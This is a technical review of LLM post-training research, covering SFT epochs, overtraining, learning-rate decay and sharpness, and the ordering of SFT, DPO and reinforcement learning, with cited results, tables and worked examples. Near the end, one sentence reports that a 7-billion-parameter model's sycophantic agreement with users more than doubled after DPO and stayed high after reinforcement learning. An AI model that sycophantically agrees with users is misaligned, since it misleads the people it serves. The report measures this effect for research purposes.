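In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether SFT scores predict results after GRPO. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. In Mistral-NeMo-12B, SFT scores improved for up to four epochs on the same data, but scores after GRPO stopped improving after two epochs of SFT. In Qwen3-4B, SFT substantially raised the score before GRPO but lowered the score after it.

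However, some repetition helped, and the harm came from passes after the second. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO.

Kang and colleagues found that loss on held-out examples and pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, both predicted the final score better than accuracy after SFT did. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy after SFT predicted the final score with an R² of 0.57, compared with 0.88 for held-out loss and 0.87 for pass@64. For the Mistral model, the figures were 0.29, 0.79 and 0.57.

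Held-out loss is useful because it can rise while accuracy is still improving. Continuing SFT after the loss starts rising, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, may therefore suit a final model better than one that will next undergo reinforcement learning. However, Kang and colleagues' comparison covers only mathematics, and they leave DPO to future work.

Closely memorising SFT data does not always hurt the next stage of training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on biographies of invented people. They used SFT to teach it to recall facts from its weights and to read new facts from the prompt, then used GRPO to train it on questions that needed both skills. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall the business partner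 from its weights.

In one experiment, GRPO started from four SFT checkpoints. Its results improved strongly as the SFT training loss fell from 0.44 to 0.16, and were best at a loss of about 0.05. Training further to a loss of 0.0004, by which point the model had nearly memorised its training data, neither improved the results significantly nor harmed them. During this extra training, entropy on the test questions fell from 0.129 to 0.071, so the more confident starting model did not learn less from GRPO.

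One likely reason is that GRPO trained a different task from the one the model had memorised. After SFT on the separate skills, the model answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly. At a 25% success rate, about one in ten groups of eight answers would have identical rewards, so GRPO could learn from most groups. For facts about people, memorisation is also the purpose of SFT.

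What the model learned in SFT mattered more than how confident it was. Cheng and colleagues compared this model, trained on the separate skills, with one that had almost the same entropy but was trained directly on the combined questions. On questions with relationships missing from the training questions, GRPO raised the first model's accuracy from about 22% to 51%, but the second model's only from 26% to 33%.

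### Which explanations apply to DPO

Vanishing reward variance does not apply to DPO on fixed pairs, because the model doesn't sample answers during training. Every pair already contains a better and a worse answer, and the factor that scales its gradient starts at 0.5 no matter how confident the checkpoint is.

A related problem can appear earlier, when developers sample the pairs from the SFT model. A prompt yields a pair only if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong. With eight answers per prompt and a success rate of 2%, about 85% of prompts yield no pair, by the same calculation as for GRPO. Developers can see this shortage before DPO begins and sample more answers. For Li and colleagues, longer SFT probably had the opposite effect, because it raised a low success rate and so may have produced more pairs with a correct answer.

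The confidence of the starting checkpoint may matter more for DPO, which usually also uses that checkpoint as its reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and DPO raises the log-probability of the good one relative to the bad one by 5. If the reference model gave the good answer a probability of 10%, DPO raises it to 94%. If long SFT had reduced that starting probability to 0.1%, the same change raises it to only 13%. The reward margin and the DPO loss are identical in both cases, so the difference would not appear in the loss curve.

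A confident start could also hurt through squeezing. Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT on the chosen answers made the probability of those answers fall more during DPO, which supports this idea. But they did not measure whether general accuracy also fell, so it is an inference that a peaked checkpoint leads to capability loss after DPO. Cheng and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because a sharper start did not harm GRPO in their model.

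The simplest explanation for smaller gains from DPO is that SFT has already taught what the preference pairs teach. That would make DPO less useful, but not harmful.

### Damage before DPO and damage from DPO

A low score after DPO can come from the checkpoint, from DPO or from both. The total change from the base model is the sum of the two stages:

$$\text{final}-\text{base}=(\text{checkpoint}-\text{base})+(\text{final}-\text{checkpoint})$$

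Suppose a base model scores 70% on general benchmarks. After one epoch of SFT it scores 69%, and DPO then lowers this to 67%. After five epochs of SFT it scores 64%, and DPO then raises this to 65%. The pipeline with more SFT ends two points lower, even though DPO added a point there and removed two in the other pipeline. Someone comparing only the final scores could wrongly conclude that long SFT had made DPO harmful. Thede and colleagues found that DPO often regained part of what SFT had lost, as it does in this example.

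Comparing only final scores can also understate the difference in GRPO's effect. In Aphale and Liu's evaluation with 128 samples, the deepest Qwen checkpoint started 0.037 ahead of the shallowest and finished 0.044 behind it. The change under GRPO was therefore 0.081 worse for the deepest checkpoint, and the final gap leaves out almost half of that difference.

By this accounting, the losses on untrained tasks in *EvoLM* were already present before PPO began, because accuracy fell with longer SFT. Zephyr's regression came from DPO, because the score fell as DPO continued from the same checkpoint, although this happened only after longer SFT. A factorial experiment would be needed to show that long SFT makes DPO itself more damaging to general accuracy. It would vary SFT length and the use of DPO independently and score every checkpoint on the same benchmarks.

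The remedy depends on whether general accuracy fell before or during DPO. If it fell before, an earlier SFT checkpoint is a better starting point. A shorter DPO run or a larger β cannot restore the lost accuracy, and a larger β also holds the model closer to the damaged reference model. If the checkpoint is sound and accuracy falls only during DPO, the developer can keep the checkpoint and change the preference pairs, the learning rate or the number of DPO steps.

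## Does a base model pretrained for longer lose more in fine-tuning?

A base model pretrained on more text usually scores higher before fine-tuning but also tends to lose more when fine-tuned. If the extra loss exceeds the initial gain, longer pretraining produces a worse assistant. Researchers have seen this reversal in SFT experiments, not DPO ones, on models with up to about a billion parameters. They have since traced much of the extra loss to the falling learning rate late in pretraining, rather than to the amount of text alone.

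### The reversal in OLMo-1B

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released its weights at many points during pretraining. The checkpoints ranged from 41 billion to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Springer and colleagues trained each one with SFT, using only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score. They used another fine-tuned OLMo-1B as the AlpacaEval opponent because GPT-4 would have won nearly every comparison.

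Before fine-tuning, the model improved on every benchmark as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token one. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, also fell. Overall, the last checkpoint performed at the level of one with half as much pretraining. Qi and colleagues point out that earlier evidence that heavily pretrained models keep improving came mainly from models without post-training, so it could not have shown this decline.

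The decline also appeared after SFT on the first Tulu collection, but not in every skill. When Springer and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about images, the later checkpoints were better at the new task, although their PIQA scores fell.

All these checkpoints came from one training run whose learning rate fell over time, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint differs from the 2.3-trillion-token one in learning rate as well as amount of text. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this problem and trained smaller models to avoid it.

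### Damage that outgrows skill

The smaller models had 15, 30 or 90 million parameters and were pretrained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each had its own complete training schedule, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end. Springer and colleagues used perplexity on held-out web text to measure how well the models kept their original skill. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

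In the simplest test, they added random noise to the finished weights:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2\Sigma)$$

θ is the weights, ε is the noise and γ sets its strength. Σ scales the noise in each layer to the typical size of that layer's weights before pretraining, so models of the same size received equally strong noise however long they had trained. The same noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining, which Springer and colleagues call "progressive sensitivity."

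Perplexity after adding noise is the base model's perplexity plus the increase the noise causes. Early in pretraining, the base model's perplexity falls faster than the noise's effect grows. Later, the base model improves too slowly to offset that growth, so total perplexity follows a U-shaped curve. With stronger noise, the total starts rising after fewer pretraining tokens.

Higher benchmark scores are better, so the curve is upside down. In an invented example, fine-tuning at a high learning rate lowers the score twice as much as fine-tuning at a low one.

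| Pretraining tokens | Base score | Loss, high rate | Final score, high rate | Loss, low rate | Final score, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 50 | 2 | 48 | 1 | 49 |
| 20 billion | 56 | 3 | 53 | 1.5 | 54.5 |
| 40 billion | 60 | 5 | 55 | 2.5 | 57.5 |
| 80 billion | 62 | 8 | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| 160 billion | 63 | 12 | 51 | 6 | 57 |

Between 40 and 80 billion tokens, the base model gains two points, but the loss from fine-tuning at the high rate grows by three, so the final score falls. At the low rate, the final score peaks at 80 billion tokens. A developer who looked only at base scores would pick the model pretrained longest in both cases.

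Real fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised web-text perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. The weights moved about equally far regardless of pretraining length, so the same amount of movement did more damage to the models pretrained for longer.

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for each model. When Springer and colleagues did so, models pretrained for long enough still had worse web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on GSM8K, Python code and two classification tasks than models pretrained for less time. On some tasks, longer pretraining also worsened performance on the new data. If the best learning rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, the smaller steps offset the model's greater sensitivity, but if it stays the same, both old and new skills suffer. Choosing a rate below the best one delays the damage, but the model learns less of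 the new task.

Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the network's error, but noise in the weights that encode the feature adds an expected 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width. Learning the feature therefore reduces the noisy network's expected error only if σ is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 1, a feature of strength 3 removes 9 and adds 3, while a later one of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 and adds 0.5. This is a possible cause of progressive sensitivity in language models, but it has not been demonstrated, because language models are not linear.

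Other groups have found related effects in larger models. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on GSM8K, meaning that a small disturbance early in fine-tuning changes the final model more. This measures stability, not lost accuracy. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a plateau instead of a reversal. After SFT on HH-RLHF, later checkpoints fitted held-out answers from that dataset better, but their loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. Models built from the later checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the model built from the final checkpoint.

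### Learning rate decay and sharpness

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, a step called decay or annealing, because smaller updates let the loss reach a lower value. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that decay also makes the model more fragile by increasing its sharpness.

Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves upward around the model's current weights. Rofin and colleagues define it as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. Other researchers use the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, connect curvature to forgetting with a standard approximation:

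$$\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta)-\mathcal L(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

𝓛 is the loss on pretraining text, Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, ‖Δ‖ is the length of that change, and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. If ‖Δ‖ is 0.2, the loss rises by 0.2 when κ is 10 and by 0.6 when κ is 30.

A high learning rate keeps a model out of sharp regions. In a valley with curvature κ, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηκ, where η is the learning rate. If ηκ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last and the model leaves the valley. A rate of 0.1 rules out curvatures above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows up to 200. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit, so lowering the rate lets it rise further. Language models are trained with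 more complicated optimisers and may not follow the rule exactly.

Rofin and colleagues tracked sharpness through the pretraining of five language models. Calculating the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much compute, so they added noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. This is close to Springer and colleagues' noise test, but repeating it through pretraining also showed when sharpness rises. The developers of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion) held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began.

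When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints with identical settings, losses on general benchmarks again jumped at the start of the decay phase. Before that phase, fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations by about the same amount at every checkpoint, even though the later ones had been trained on much more text.

This is strong circumstantial evidence, but Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Developers often switch to higher-quality data when they lower the learning rate, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The final learning rate also cannot explain why the small models in Springer and colleagues' study became more sensitive with more tokens, since they all ended at a rate of zero. Time spent at low rates might explain it, because each run spent just under a fifth of its length below a tenth of the peak rate, which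 is about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest.

To test decay more directly, Watts and colleagues pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens from the same source and changed only the length of the decay phase. A decay phase covering 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning new data (Python code and other programs) and forgetting the old. A higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, even when it made the base model worse. At least in small models, then, a longer decay phase can increase forgetting even when the amount and kind of text stay the same.

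Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates caused more forgetting among fine-tuning runs that reached the same SFT loss. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had a similar effect to raising the rate. A model with long pretraining and a full decay may therefore need a lower fine-tuning rate than its predecessors did.

### Pretraining without decay

If learning rate decay causes the fragility, pretraining without it should produce a base model that scores lower but adapts better. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using either a constant learning rate or one of several decay schedules. They then ran SFT on Tulu 3 data, trying eight learning rates for each model. Some models also had mid-training, a shorter stage on higher-quality data between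 pretraining and SFT.

The table shows the average score of the model without decay minus that of the best model with decay, in percentage points. The best decay schedule sometimes changed after SFT.

| Model and training | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
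| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the models trained without learning-rate decay scored lower than the others before SFT and higher after it. In the first row, the best base model scored 1.2 points below the constant-rate model after SFT. The gains are small, and a 0.3-point gain alone would mean little, but they are all in the same direction.

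The scores before and after fine-tuning come mostly from different benchmarks. In the runs without mid-training, the base model scores come from seven benchmarks, including ARC and HellaSwag, while the fine-tuned model scores come from AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The results therefore show that a constant learning rate can lead to a better assistant, but they don't measure how much capability each model lost in fine-tuning. A model trained without decay might also do better because it learns more from SFT.

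Yano and colleagues found that learning-rate decay left the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp. Across the seven schedules, sharpness correlated at −0.71 with the average score after SFT, but with so few schedules, that could still be chance.

Developers can also reduce sharpness directly. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They took an OLMo-2-1B model that had seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, either with SAM or with the usual optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model averaged 42.9 on the developers' benchmarks, against 43.2 for the model trained with the usual optimiser. When both models learned the fine-tuning data equally well, the SAM model lost 31% less of its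 benchmark score after SFT on mathematics and 35% less after SFT on Tulu 3. SAM did not reduce forgetting after SFT on text about music.

With the usual optimiser, their smaller models also became more fragile on three of the five fine-tuning datasets once pretraining loss fell to about 3.43. Models trained with SAM reached the same loss without becoming more fragile. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that a network has limited capacity and must lose more when it has already learned more.

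Sharpness is still only a rough predictor of forgetting. When fine-tuning moved the weights far, Springer and colleagues found that the curvature formula greatly underestimated the damage, whereas Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually overestimated it.

### A more gradual start to fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a finished base model cannot change its pretraining schedule, but may still be able to limit the damage. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment and saw the same decline with ordinary SFT. They then blended the pretraining loss into the start of fine-tuning:

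$$J_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{pretraining}}+\alpha\,J_{\text{SFT}}$$

Each J is the loss on one kind of data, and α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. After that, training continues as ordinary SFT. A simpler alternative, called replay, mixes in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning, much as Ouyang and colleagues did during PPO for InstructGPT.

Both methods reduced the decline. With the gradual transition, scores held steady or rose as pretraining got longer, and the best result on Tulu data came from the last checkpoint, supposedly the most over-trained. So the reversal in OLMo-1B is not a fixed property of the base model. However, Patil and colleagues tried only three learning rates, the lowest being 1 × 10⁻⁵, so they did not test whether ordinary SFT at a lower rate would have done as well. Their method also needs either a close substitute for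 the pretraining text or the text itself, which the developers of many downloadable models do not release.

### Larger models and DPO

Springer and colleagues found no reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. This could mean that larger models are more robust, or that this one was not trained for long enough. It was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at roughly 2,500. If that ratio determines the turning point, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, with 15 trillion tokens, has a ratio of about 1,900. But the turning point might not depend on this ratio, and a different learning rate schedule could move it.

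The 8-billion-parameter models tested by Yano and colleagues had seen only about 60 tokens per parameter before mid-training. The results therefore show that decay can make a larger model adapt less well, but they don't settle whether longer pretraining eventually does too. Most of Rofin and colleagues' experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

None of these groups tested DPO. Watts and colleagues list preference optimisation as an open question, and Yano and colleagues leave the stages after SFT to future work.

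In the noise test, even random changes to the weights do more damage after longer pretraining, which gives some reason to expect the same effect with DPO. The size of the effect would depend on how far DPO moves the weights and in which directions. DPO often uses a lower learning rate than SFT (one fifth as high in CapTrack's main runs), which should delay any reversal. It also usually starts from an SFT checkpoint, whose sharpness may differ from the base model's. The SFT results therefore cannot show how much accuracy a model with longer pretraining would lose in DPO.

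## Does the order of the training stages matter?

The last stage of training often has the strongest influence on a model's behaviour, so the same stages in a different order can produce a different model. Order also affects how much a model can learn from a later stage. The effect on general accuracy looks much smaller. When one group reversed the order of DPO and GRPO after the same SFT stage, MMLU scores differed by at most 0.4 points.

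### Why the stages do not commute

The order of the training stages affects the result because each stage starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. SFT moves the weight 80% of the way to 1, and DPO moves it 80% of the way to −1. Running SFT first moves the weight to 0.8 and then to −0.64, while running DPO first moves it to −0.8 and then to 0.64.

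Order also changes which model DPO uses as its reference. As with an over-trained SFT checkpoint, the same reward margin can leave the chosen answer more or less likely, depending on the reference model. The SFT loss has no reference model, so if SFT comes last, no term in the loss preserves what the model learned during DPO.

### A proof that training in sequence can fall short

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that running the two stages in sequence can leave a model short of the best compromise between them, however long the training. They judge a compromise by a weighted average of the two losses:

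$$\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on DPO. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, as when a developer continues to train a finished assistant. It uses a model with one adjustable number θ, one preference pair and one SFT example, which give the losses

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

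DPO always lowers θ, while SFT always raises it. With λ = 0.5, the mixed loss is lowest at θ = −5, where it is 2.58. A long DPO stage takes θ below −10, and an equally long SFT stage then raises it above 0, where the mixed loss is at least 2.85. The proof does not cover the usual order, SFT followed by DPO, in which the SFT model would become the reference and change the DPO loss.

Fernando and colleagues also proved that alternating between the two losses can reach the best compromise. Both proofs assume a simplified model, in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). The features φ are fixed numbers that describe the prompt and answer, and training changes only the weights θ. Both losses are then convex, so training on either one can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest point.

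A language model fits this description only if training changes just its last layer. Fernando and colleagues trained LoRA matrices in the attention layers, which changes the features too, so the guarantee for alternating does not apply to their own experiments. The negative result is harder to dismiss, because one case in which sequential training fails is enough to prove it. But that case pairs two directly conflicting examples and trains on each as long as necessary. A large network may have many parameter settings that suit both datasets, and real DPO runs are often short.

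It is also unclear how much ordinary SFT and preference datasets conflict. Fernando and colleagues matched SFT prompts with similar prompts in their preference data and found some pairs whose answers had almost nothing in common. They call this evidence inconclusive because most matched prompts shared sentence structure rather than meaning.

### Alternating between SFT and DPO

At each step, ALRIGHT, the simpler of the two algorithms, updates the model on preference pairs with probability λ and on SFT examples otherwise.

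The other, MAXRIGHT, updates the model on whichever loss is further from its best value, after weighting the gaps by λ and 1 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.60 with a best value of 0.40, and the SFT loss is 1.30 with a best value of 1.20. The weighted gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the next update uses DPO. MAXRIGHT needs separate training runs to estimate the best values. To save computation, Fernando and colleagues compared the losses only every ten steps.

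They tested both algorithms on Llama-3-8B, using 24,000 SFT examples written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The sequential runs started with SFT and split four epochs between the two stages. "Mix" computes both losses at every step, which took up to 58% longer. The win rate is how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the HH-RLHF test data.

| Measure and balance of training | Sequential | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
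|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mostly SFT | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU, equal | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU, mostly DPO | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate, mostly SFT | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate, equal | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate, mostly DPO | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

Fernando and colleagues report gains of up to 3% on MMLU, tested with one solved example in the prompt. The largest gain is 2.82 points, for ALRIGHT with mostly DPO. In two of the six comparisons, their algorithms scored lower than sequential training, and the differences follow no clear pattern as λ changes. The table has no score for the starting model, so it doesn't show whether any of the schedules caused forgetting.

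The gains in win rate are much larger and appear at every balance of SFT and DPO. However, the joint methods stopped once they reached a target combination of the two losses, while sequential training ran for all four epochs, so some of the sequential disadvantage could come from training for too long. The joint methods also needed a reference model, which came from a separate four-epoch SFT run, so alternating still required SFT beforehand.

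### DPO from a base model or an instruction-tuned one

Developers can also skip their own SFT stage and apply DPO to a base model or a released instruction-tuned model. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compared these starting points in more than 300 experiments with LoRA and a variant that uses less memory. The table shows results for Mistral-7b and its instruction-tuned version after DPO on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for harmlessness and helpfulness. A classifier scored the models' responses to 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with higher scores meaning less toxicity.

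| DPO data | Base, MMLU (%) | Base, toxicity score | Instruct, MMLU (%) | Instruct, toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 1.255 | 53.5 | 1.273 |
| Harmlessness | 59.0 | −3.701 | 52.9 | 3.520 |
| Helpfulness | 59.4 | −9.375 | 53.5 | 2.170 |
| Both | 59.3 | −9.419 | 53.1 | −0.025 |

DPO barely changed MMLU from either starting point, but it sharply worsened the base model's toxicity score, even when the training data rewarded harmlessness. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have chosen the base model with DPO, because it scored about six points higher than the instruction-tuned one. The researchers suggest that a base model cannot represent the reward that DPO relies on. Zephyr also did badly when its developers skipped SFT.

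*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used 13 benchmarks to test DPO and its variants after SFT, without SFT, and on an instruction-tuned model. The methods improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning. Starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness, but this may be due as much to the data that model's developers used as to the earlier training stage, because released models are trained differently from those the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

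The settings of the earlier stage can matter, as well as whether it is run. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that lowering the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a Llama 3 model, and to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral, improved the SFT checkpoints moderately, and that the improvement was much larger after DPO with unchanged settings. A developer who compared only the SFT checkpoints would have underestimated the benefit of the lower rate. SFT scores can also mislead developers when they choose how many epochs to run.

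### Reinforcement learning after SFT or DPO

The Olmo 3 paper tests whether reinforcement learning works better starting from an SFT model or from one that has also been trained with DPO. Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter Think model were trained for 1,000 steps on the same mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, with problems filtered to suit each starting model. The average below covers ten benchmarks. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

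| Stages | Average | MMLU | GPQA | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 74.9 | 45.8 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.8 | 48.6 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 77.4 | 42.7 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 77.9 | 50.2 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

The pipeline with DPO finished 2.2 points ahead on average. The DPO model was already 2.6 points ahead before reinforcement learning, which added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so most of the final advantage came from DPO. GPQA is an exception, because reinforcement learning lowered the SFT model's score and raised the DPO model's. Reinforcement learning also more than recovered the points DPO had lost on IFEval. Each score comes from a single run, and the experiment adds DPO before reinforcement learning without testing the reverse order.

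Ettinger and colleagues also found that which method should come next depends on what a model has already learned. When they gave a development version of the SFT model more SFT on the chosen answers from their preference pairs, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5 and its MMLU score from 76.1 to 72.6. Using DPO instead, on pairs containing answers from the same stronger model, raised the average to 72.9 and lowered MMLU only to 75.5. They suspect that copying the chosen answers did harm because those answers were weaker than the model's earlier SFT data, but that the contrast with much worse answers was still useful.

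Later stages can remove earlier gains or leave earlier faults in place. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, DPO raised factual recall on PopQA from 16.5 to 20.7, but it fell to 14.1 after reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the final model could wrongly blame reinforcement learning for this behaviour.

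Some developers now return to SFT late in the pipeline. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO followed by two reinforcement learning runs, another round of SFT and a third reinforcement learning run. The developers added the SFT because the second run had brought little improvement and become unstable. They also allowed longer answers from that point on, so the later scores do not isolate the effect of the extra SFT.

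### When equal accuracy hides a difference

Two checkpoints with the same score can respond differently to the next training stage. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared Qwen3-4B-Base for reinforcement learning in two ways. They trained some versions with SFT on correct solutions from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and others by distillation from the same teacher on answers the student wrote. They tested the models on mathematics and science.

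The distilled and SFT versions started reinforcement learning with similar accuracy, with the SFT versions slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the distilled versions scored 38.5% to 43.1%, and the SFT versions scored 33.4% to 36.8%. Aphale and Liu used entropy to explain why long SFT can harm GRPO, but it does not explain this gap. The two groups overlapped in entropy at the start, and some SFT versions with higher entropy still finished lower. The distilled models also had more text to learn from, because distillation used four student answers per question while SFT used one stored solution.

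Reversing the order of reinforcement learning and distillation removed most of the benefit. A student trained with reinforcement learning first began distillation at 38.5% accuracy and ended at 28.4%, slightly below the 29.2% of a student that went straight from the base model to distillation. A student given 150 steps of SFT before distillation went from 33.4% to 35.3%. As the accuracy of the student trained with reinforcement learning fell, its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, so it was learning from distillation but losing what it had learned before.

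Acikgoz and colleagues showed that accuracy alone is not enough to choose a checkpoint. They did not run DPO, so we can't tell from their results which checkpoint would be best for it.

### Two rounds of DPO

Developers can also run a second round of DPO after the first, for example to add a new goal to an aligned model. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two goals in turn, using four datasets and both orders. Each stage used the model produced by the previous stage as its reference. For testing, they kept the original Llama model as a fixed reference, because the reward margin returns to zero whenever the reference changes.

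The table shows accuracy on the first goal, measured as the share of held-out pairs on which training widened the gap in favour of the chosen answer compared with the original model. A score of 50% is therefore neutral.

| Dataset | First goal | Second goal | After first stage (%) | After second stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
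| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 |

The second stage reduced the gain on the first goal in five of the eight runs but never erased it. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness kept about two thirds of its gain over the neutral level when helpfulness was trained second, while helpfulness kept only a third when harmlessness was trained second. On UltraFeedback, training on either goal also improved the other. These figures measure preferences between given answers, not general knowledge or reasoning.

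Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the two goals pushed the weights in opposite directions, as SFT and DPO do in Fernando and colleagues' proof. They measured the cosine between the two goals' gradients, which is −1 when the gradients are opposite and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in every run, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular and the second goal did not directly reverse the first. Accuracy on the first goal fell by 9.9 points in the run with the highest average. Conflict between gradients therefore explains this forgetting poorly, at least within the LoRA weights they measured.

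### Five paths from the same base models

With a single sequence of stages, it is hard to separate the last stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained three base models along five paths. All began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The researchers trained the models on survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree, and varied the share of answers from each group.

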